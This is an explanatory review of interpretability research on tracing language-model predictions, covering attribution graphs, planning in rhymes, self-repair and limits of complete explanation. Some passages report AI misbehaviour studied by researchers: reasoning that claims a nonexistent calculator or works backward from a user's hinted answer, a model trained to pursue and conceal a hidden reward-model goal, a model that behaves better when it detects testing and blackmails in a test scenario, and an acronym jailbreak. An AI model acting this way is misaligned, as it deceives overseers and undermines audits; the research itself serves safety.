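Resampling shows which parts of a text mattered for the outcome, but not which parts of the prompt led to them. Many attribution methods add up scores for each prompt token's direct effect on each generated token, so they miss any influence that passed through text the model had already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a way to include this indirect influence.

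For each generated token, they apply an existing attribution method to all the earlier text, set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest by their total. The results form a matrix $A$, in which each row gives the shares of direct influence on one token. The total influence, direct and indirect, comes from the series that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning, except that the nodes are now tokens instead of parts of a single computation:

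$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model replies with the three tokens "Texas", ":" and "Austin". The numbers in this example are invented, and only two words of the prompt have any influence.

| Generated token | Direct: "Dallas" | Direct: "capital" | Direct: "Texas" | Direct: ":" | Total: "Dallas" | Total: "capital" |
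|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ":" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "Austin" | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.6 × 0.80 through "Texas" plus 0.1 × 0.60 through the colon, or 0.54. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would give "capital" all the credit.

Walker and Ewetz tested this with five attribution methods on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using whole sentences instead of tokens to save computation. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. Including indirect influence improved this score by 40% on average and by up to 134%. In another test, they deleted the highest-ranked sentences first and recorded how quickly the original output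 became less likely. Here the average improvement was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. The deletion test is probably the better evidence, because the first score rewards an even spread of credit, which might favour a method that passes credit along.

Walker and Ewetz present their graph as an abstraction, not as a reading of the model's internal computation. The graph leaves out anything that made a token less likely, because negative scores become unstable when multiplied along long paths. The method in *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps both supporting and opposing influence, and measures how much the log-probability of a response changes when parts of the context are masked. On one model, it was 6 to 24 percentage points better than FlashTrace at finding a relevant passage in a long text. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), FlashTrace follows influence back through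 generated tokens for a limited number of steps. These methods all take the response as given, so they do not cover what the model would have written if sampling had gone differently.

The indirect routes are longer when a model works as an agent, calling tools and acting on the results over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that in turn 28 promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise rests on the agent's assessment in turn 24, which combined the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 with an insurance record that a tool returned in turn 9. But a single round of attribution pointed to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

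Tang and colleagues apply attribution repeatedly. They find the turns that most influenced the promise, then the turns that influenced those, until they reach something the user or the developer wrote. When they reach a tool result, they go back to the turn in which the agent called the tool. Across four models, they found 82% to 94% of the original sources in their benchmark this way, compared with 11% to 38% using a single round of attribution.

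But AI models wrote the reference answers, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with those annotations rather than with the model's internal causes. For part of the benchmark, they used small open models to trace conversations that GPT-4.1 had written. These traces can help check a claim by showing where its information came from, but they can't show how GPT-4.1 used that information.

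### Comparing written reasoning with circuits

Researchers have started to use circuit tracing, which examines a model's internal computation, to check whether written reasoning matches that computation. Tracing every token of a long text takes too much memory, so Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trace only selected tokens in each sentence. They skip tokens that the model predicted with near certainty. They replace each remaining candidate with an alternative, have the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and keep the candidates whose replacement most changes the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions.

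A small neural network then compresses each sentence's circuit into a vector. A second vector for each sentence comes from the model's average activity in layer 15 while processing it. The software links the sentences into two graphs, one for each kind of vector, and measures the distance between the graphs. This distance grows when corresponding sentences or the links between sentences differ. If it exceeds a threshold, the software classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

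The classification was right 69% to 78% of the time on four datasets of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, while an AI judge that used only the written text was right 53% to 74% of the time. The method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than an earlier method that traces every token. The earlier method ran out of memory on two of the datasets.

These figures measure agreement with human annotators, who looked for signs such as reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen. The annotators did not know what had happened inside the model. Because Shen and colleagues trained their detector on such labels, it may have learned which circuits tend to accompany suspicious-looking text. It also transferred poorly between maths problems and the other subjects. The results suggest that circuits contain useful information about faithfulness, which could help people who monitor written reasoning as a safeguard.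 However, the detector's score does not show what the model did instead of following the reasoning it wrote.

### Features for a whole turn

Another approach is to stop building the explanation from tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

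Here $T$ is the set of positions in the turn and $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token and preserves the topic or tone of the whole turn. A sparse autoencoder trained on these averages has about 128 active features per turn at a given layer, however long the turn is.

In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while those of the turn-averaged autoencoder included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle, which is what someone reviewing the conversation would want to know.

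Across 2,000 turns, an AI judge preferred the turn-averaged features to one version of the ordinary features as a description of the turn about 80% of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, but a second judge model preferred the turn-averaged features with or without that text. Ordinary features were better for identifying a turn among ten, with 95% accuracy compared with 74%, because they often respond to specific words. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, asks readers to treat it as preliminary.

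The averages also make attribution graphs much smaller. For a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, Der and colleagues estimate about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for ordinary features. They traced one 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied and finally produced repetitive text. They used the graph to link the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety, assembling the chain by hand.

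Other tests gave weaker results. Der and colleagues wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and asked eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence always rose, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The graph's edges also predicted the effects of interventions less well than the edges for ordinary features did, and the predictions got worse as conversations got longer. An average also can't show where within a turn the model's behavior changed. Turn-averaged features are better suited to finding out what a conversation was about and which turns to examine than to explaining how the model produced its words.

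### From one input to every input

Even a perfect explanation of a whole conversation would cover only that conversation, because a different prompt activates other features and changes where the attention heads attend.

Explanations of the same output on different prompts may involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" did so only in some contexts, so someone who had explained the word on one prompt would have to redo part of the work on the next.

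Reading the weights directly might avoid this, because they are the same for every prompt. If a signal stays at one token position and passes through no attention head, the virtual weight $V_{st}$ from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is a fixed number. In principle, a table of these numbers would show how the replacement model's features are connected for all inputs.

The difficulty is interference. The features' directions overlap in the residual stream, so almost every pair of features has some connection. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects anything. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many were with features that had no clear relation to games.

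They tried to filter out the interference by using how often features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

The fraction is the average activation of the source, weighted towards tokens where the target is strongly active. If a source has a virtual weight of 0.9 but is never active together with the target, its score is 0. A source with a virtual weight of 0.3 and an average activation of 2 when the target is active has a score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

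The correction also hides some real connections. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together, and their score is 0, as it is for interference. A score of 0 may also mean only that the sampled text never activated both features together, and the connection would matter on an unusual prompt that did. The formula omits everything that attention heads move between positions, which depends on where each head attends on a particular prompt.

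Global weights worked best for a small, well-defined task. For adding two numbers from 0 to 99, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Ordinary text has far too many cases to go through this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

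## What has tracing predictions revealed so far?

Researchers have traced individual predictions that looked interesting, but nobody has explained every token of even a short chatbot reply. The best-known results come from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They got satisfying insight from roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published only successes. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

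A traced prediction can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. The selection probably also favours mechanisms that depend little on where attention heads attend, because the 2025 graphs did not cover that. Lindsey and colleagues tested their examples with interventions, which makes the individual mechanisms more credible but doesn't make the sample representative.

### Recalling a fact in two steps

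Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by first identifying Texas or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly.

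Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it give answers that were not capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues later got the same result with this replacement on Gemma-2 2B.

In a review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode report that Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model, also has both the shortcut and the Texas step.

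*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested the finding on 100 questions of this type, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated pipeline labelled the features in each graph and sorted them into groups. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right feature was in the graph but not in a group. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. Results from all 100 questions are much better evidence that the mechanism is common than a few chosen graphs would be. But the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for, which they would not know for most tokens.

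### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only at the end of the line, and a reader could not have told the difference from the couplet alone.

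When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either the transcoder missed such features in the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

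Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because neither the model nor its transcoder is public. Tests on open models have given conflicting results.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and suppressing it early both removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. No feature met these criteria, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

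The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which requires a sorting rule containing the number 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a similar split in Qwen3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant", which lead it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, it usually doesn't retrieve the rhyme until near the end of the second line, when attention heads retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first. Changing the sound features there made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before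 the new rhyme did not make it more likely.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They averaged the activity of a model over many lines with the same rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and added the difference to the residual stream at one token near the end of the first line:

$$s = 1.5\left(\bar{x}_{new} - \bar{x}_{old}\right)$$

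Here $\bar{x}_{old}$ and $\bar{x}_{new}$ are the two averages, and the factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, this steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it. In a second test, without steering, the researchers took the second line of each couplet, removed its last word and had the model complete it without seeing the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rhyme had influenced the earlier words. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models of this size.

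Part of the disagreement is about where the intervention takes place. Steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line, which determines the rhyme. Changing the activity there would affect the rhyme even in a model that uses that word only when predicting the end of the second line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rhyme information had already moved to the newline as specific candidate words.

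Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this move in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activity. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe at the newline could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activity at the newline with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The other models almost never switched, so they were not using the rhyme information at the newline, even where a probe could read it.

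Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also got a negative result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering with transcoder features rarely worked except at the last token before the rhyming word. When Jacopin injected a word at the newline, it nearly always became the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, not from attribution graphs, and so could have missed features that represent a plan. But replacing the newline's entire residual stream, which requires no choice of features, produced the other rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, versus 4 without the replacement.

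There is therefore good evidence of planning at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku and one open model, but not in language models generally. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no sign of this planning.

### Adding two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in the graph. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, which gives the approximate size of the sum. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, which gives the last digit. Together the two paths select 95.

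When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Someone who saw only the correct answer and this explanation would have had little reason to suspect that the model had used a different method.

The feature for 6 and 9 also appears in text with no written sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year 1995, which is the volume number added to the year before the journal's founding. Those numbers end in 6 and 9, so the year of publication ends in 5. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This supports the researchers' interpretation better than the original sum does, because they had not chosen the feature to explain citations.

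It is less clear whether these features are the model's real units of arithmetic. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues cites another study's evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show addition as a table of separate cases. A transcoder may break a continuous structure into pieces that give the right answer on each prompt but hide the general procedure. The review compares a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program.

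Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found a similar mismatch in GPT-2. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. An earlier study had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones for a wide range of starting years. Some of Goodfire's features promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The features were interpretable, but the known mechanism would have been hard to recover from this graph alone.

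### Written reasoning that differs from the computation

Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its reasoning. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did use the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

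In the third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4 as the answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. According to the graph, it had started from the user's answer and divided by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In the square root problem, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

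A behavioural test, changing the suggested answer, is enough to show that the hint influenced the model. Tracing also showed that the model worked backward from the answer to a step that appears earlier in the text. It did not explain why the model used the hint, which probably depends on attention. The researchers also had a clear guess beforehand, so the case doesn't show that tracing would find such reasoning in an ordinary conversation.

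### Several tokens of one reply

One of the case studies comes closer to explaining a reply token by token. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and say how to make what they spell. The model wrote "BOMB" and one sentence of instructions before it refused to continue. From the text, the model seems to have recognised the request and answered anyway.

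The graph for the first token suggested that separate features extracted each initial and promoted the matching letter, and that nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb. The next few tokens came mostly from copying and grammar. Features for harmful requests contributed to the output only at the start of the second sentence, where they promoted "However". When Lindsey and colleagues activated a feature for making a bomb on the token "BOMB", the model could refuse immediately. Asking the model not to use punctuation removed the sentence break and made it somewhat more likely to comply.

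The graphs leave out inactive features, so they could not show directly why the model had not refused sooner. The researchers had to compare them with the graph for a plain request, which the model refused at once.

### A hidden goal

In the last case, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data included made-up reports claiming that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to satisfy some of these preferences and not to mention them. It then began to satisfy other preferences from the reports, which it had not been trained to satisfy.

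Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these preferences that responded almost only to text about the invented reports. Yet it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they kept the text but removed the conversation format, it was active in only one of them. Suppressing this feature and several related ones made the odd behaviour much rarer.

| Behaviour | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
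|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

Tests of behaviour could have revealed each of these habits, but not their shared internal cause, or that this cause was active in conversations where the model behaved normally. One exception was the model's recommendation of chocolate as a soup ingredient, which came mostly from other paths, presumably because the model had been trained on that habit directly. The researchers also knew about the goal before they started, so they did not have to discover it.

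### Audits before release

Developers would like to find such goals before they release a model. So far, internal analysis has helped these audits most clearly through simpler tools than tracing. A probe can detect information in a model's activity, and steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but neither shows the chain of features that led to a particular token.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, some of these representations were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing them made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. One misalignment score rose from 0%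 to 8%, as the forum post *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports. The model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. This kind of steering was enough to show that the behavioural tests alone had made the model look safer than it was.

Anthropic has since tried attribution graphs in its audits too. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it lists them among the methods it "experimented with", along with sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The internal analyses in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview used sparse autoencoder features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features had affected the output, which takes less work than tracing how the features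 affected one another.

Connections between features can help auditors choose what to examine. In preliminary work from May 2026, Anthropic looked at several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that had similar descriptions related to desperation. Only one was connected to later features for acting on desperation. Strengthening that feature made the model commit blackmail in a test scenario, while strengthening the others had no effect. In a broader test with ten groups of similar features, an AI judge tried to pick the one in each group that affected a given answer. Information about connections improved the judge's score from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5.

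No decision to release or withhold a model is known to have been based on tracing, at least among Anthropic's models up to April 2026. Lindsey and colleagues had advised against relying on their method for such decisions. They wrote that finding no problem in a model would be only weak evidence of safety, because there was a significant chance that the method had missed a problem.

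## Is a complete explanation possible?

Lindsey and colleagues were warning about a method that misses much of what a model computes, and later methods will presumably miss less. Researchers disagree about whether any method could capture everything relevant, either to a single prediction or to all the things a model might do.

### Too long for a person to hold

One argument against complete explanation is that it may be too long for a person to understand. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) compares language models to the weather and to living organisms, which consist of huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte.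 Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

A description of *b* bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ models. A kilobyte has about 8,000 bits and a terabyte about 8 trillion, so almost none of the possible terabyte-sized models have an exact one-kilobyte description. Trained weights are not random and probably contain a lot of redundancy, but an exact one-kilobyte description would still require compressing them by a factor of a billion.

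The usual reply is that a person needs to understand only the part of the model relevant to a particular question. Engineers fix bugs in programs with millions of lines of code that none of them has read in full. The counting argument also has little bearing on single predictions. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 16 bits of information, and Kervadec and colleagues could often recover the most likely token from about 0.1% of a model's operations. The size of the weights therefore doesn't set a minimum length for the explanation of one token.

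Some predictions may still have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who picks one of two adjacent parking spaces. Sometimes there is a clear reason, such as shade from a tree, but often the choice results from many small influences that the driver couldn't list. A model's choice between "big" and "large" could be similar. A complete account would then list thousands of small contributions, all correct, with no pattern that a reader could learn from.

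### Hidden structure

A commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that looking only at the relevant part of a model doesn't solve the problem. According to the commenter, nobody can answer every question about a model without handing the work to another system, because models absorb much of the world's vast detail and no person can hold it all. Even with as much time as necessary and the ability to look up whatever each question requires, a person could be certain of an answer only by showing that no structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. That again requires the detail of the whole model.

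For example, a hundred attribution graphs might all show a model identifying a state before naming its capital, but the model might not always do this. It could have a separate mechanism that takes over when the question is in Portuguese, and the graphs would not include that mechanism if it was inactive on all hundred prompts. Ruling it out means examining parts of the model that seem unrelated to the question.

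The objection is strongest against claims about every input. A single forward pass is a finite calculation that software can record in full, so the record includes everything that affected the result. But an explanation usually goes beyond the record. Saying that the "Texas" features led the model to write "Austin" implies that it would have written something else without them. That would have been a different pass, which never took place and in which other parts of the model might have become active.

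Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find explanations that each hold for a small range of inputs and together cover all the relevant ones, without finding one that holds for all of them. Such a collection could still be useful, but its users would need a reliable way to tell which explanation applies to a new prompt, and hidden structure could interfere with that step too.

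The first commenter also considers the weaker goal of well-supported answers instead of certainty. The commenter was once more optimistic about this, but now thinks self-repair and "negative heads" make it hard in practice.

### Self-repair and parts that work against the output

Self-repair occurs when researchers remove part of a model and later parts compensate for some of the loss. Negative heads are attention heads that lower the score of the token the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) showed that the two are connected in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" sentences, where the right answer is "Mary".

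Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Two later heads, called negative heads, lower the score of "Mary" because they suppress whatever the model is already predicting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name movers raise the gap between "Mary" and "John" by 3 and the negative heads lower it by 1. If a researcher removes the name movers, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the negative heads have little to suppress and their −1 disappears. The gap falls by only 2, which underestimates the name movers' effect by a third.

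To measure the real effect, McDougall and colleagues recorded what each later head *c* contributed to the gap before the removal ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The head's share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads accounted for 39%. Some of the rest came from heads that had no large negative effect in the intact model but started to support "Mary" after the name movers were removed.

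Directly removing negative heads also misleads researchers. In the invented example, removing them widens the gap by 1, so a search that keeps only the parts whose removal shrinks the gap would leave them out, even though they help determine the model's probabilities.

The effect also occurs in other models and with sentences that were not specially designed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage it to develop backups. Removing one layer affected only a few later ones, which limits where researchers have to look for the compensation.

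Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

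Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no correction factor would work. Sometimes there was almost no self-repair, and sometimes removing a head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation or follow simple rules.

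Part of it doesn't even come from other heads or neurons. The final rescaling divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor *S′* is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes, the effect on the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

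Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S* is 2% larger than *S′*. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Attribution graphs hold this factor constant, so they can't show its effect.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers remove the head. They tested one head in a small Pythia model on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The factor shrank on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

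### A simple rule for self-repair?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that self-repair does have a single explanation. They think the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part were already opposing it before it was removed.

They gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal activity. At −1 it has the activity from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. For many later parts of the model, the contribution to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

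$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the part contributes independently of the core, and the slope $\gamma$ is fixed. A part with a negative slope is a "counterweight". With invented values of 1 for "own" and −3 for $\gamma$, it behaves like this:

| State of the core | $\lambda$ | Contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | −2 |
| Half of its signal gone | 0.5 | −0.5 |
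| All of its signal gone | 0 | +1 |
| Reversed | −1 | +4 |

The part follows the same rule throughout, but a researcher who compared only the first and third rows would think that it had changed from opposing the answer to supporting it in order to preserve the prediction. A neuron in Gemma-2-9B behaved similarly, going from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

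This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Setting a part to zero, or to its average, changes it by a different amount on each prompt, so the apparent repair would vary even if the slope stayed the same.

Of the 81 parts that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to three doses and tested them on two they had left out, where the predictions were typically off by 9% of a part's range. The strength of the slope also correlated with how closely the part's input weights matched the core's output (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model), so researchers could to some extent predict which parts would compensate before removing anything.

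This result is encouraging but narrow evidence against the claim that self-repair is intractable. It covers one main task, and the researchers had selected parts that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". The weights predicted a slope's strength but not whether the part opposed or reinforced the core, and the straight line held only between −1 and 1. On the "John and Mary" sentences, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for randomly chosen parts on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found the noise.

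### The long tail and "dark matter"

Even if researchers could predict all the compensation, they might still be missing some features. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic and co-author of *Zoom In*, has suggested that much of what neural networks contain may be effectively unobservable, like dark matter in astronomy.

The worry comes from how dictionaries of features arise. A transcoder or sparse autoencoder learns features that reduce its average error, and a feature that is active on one token in a billion hardly affects the average. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a model has a billion features, the second most common is active half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Many things in language, including words, roughly follow such a pattern. The most common *K* of the *N* features then account for the following share of all activity:

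$$\text{share} \approx \frac{\ln K + 0.58}{\ln N + 0.58}$$

| Features in the dictionary | Share of feature activity covered |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% |
| 10 million | 78% |
| 100 million | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of features adds about 11 percentage points of coverage. If 20 features are active on an average token, a perfect dictionary of 10 million features would still miss about four of them. The rarest features would be active about once in a billion tokens, so finding a thousand examples of one would require about a trillion tokens of text.

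Real dictionaries may do worse than this because larger ones can use much of their added capacity to split known features, as Bushnaq and colleagues found. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski also saw signs of some new structure. There is little evidence so far that larger dictionaries alone will remove the dark matter.

Even a complete catalogue of features might not fully explain a model. The AI Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines the assumption behind the search for features, that a large enough list of them would completely describe a model. This requires both that the model's computation consists of such units and that each unit stands for something people can interpret. If only the first is true, a researcher might isolate every unit and still be unable to say what many of them mean.

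Different units might avoid part of the problem. Neurons are already part of the model, so all of them can be listed, and Cammarata's preliminary audit left few unexplained. The number of pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition also levelled off, as one would expect if a small model has a limited number of mechanisms. But if a few hundred thousand neurons have to represent millions of rare things, they presumably do so in combination. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so rare behaviour may still be hard to find among the combinations.

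Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that rare cases matter most, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule works, and a simplified account leaves those situations out. They describe a 2021 study in which a neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one collection of text but responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in another. A label for a neuron can therefore seem complete only because the researcher hasn't seen the exceptions.

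### Does understanding get easier as it grows?

The arguments so far suggest that the last few percent of a model will be the hardest to explain, but Cammarata expects the opposite. He compares interpretability to a crossword, where each solved word supplies letters for the words that cross it. If researchers already know what feeds into a neuron and what it affects, few explanations of the neuron will fit. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than understanding only the parts someone cares about. Researchers who started with a vague concept such as deception would have to search for it among unexplained neurons. If they had already explained most of the network, they could see which smaller mechanisms contribute to it.

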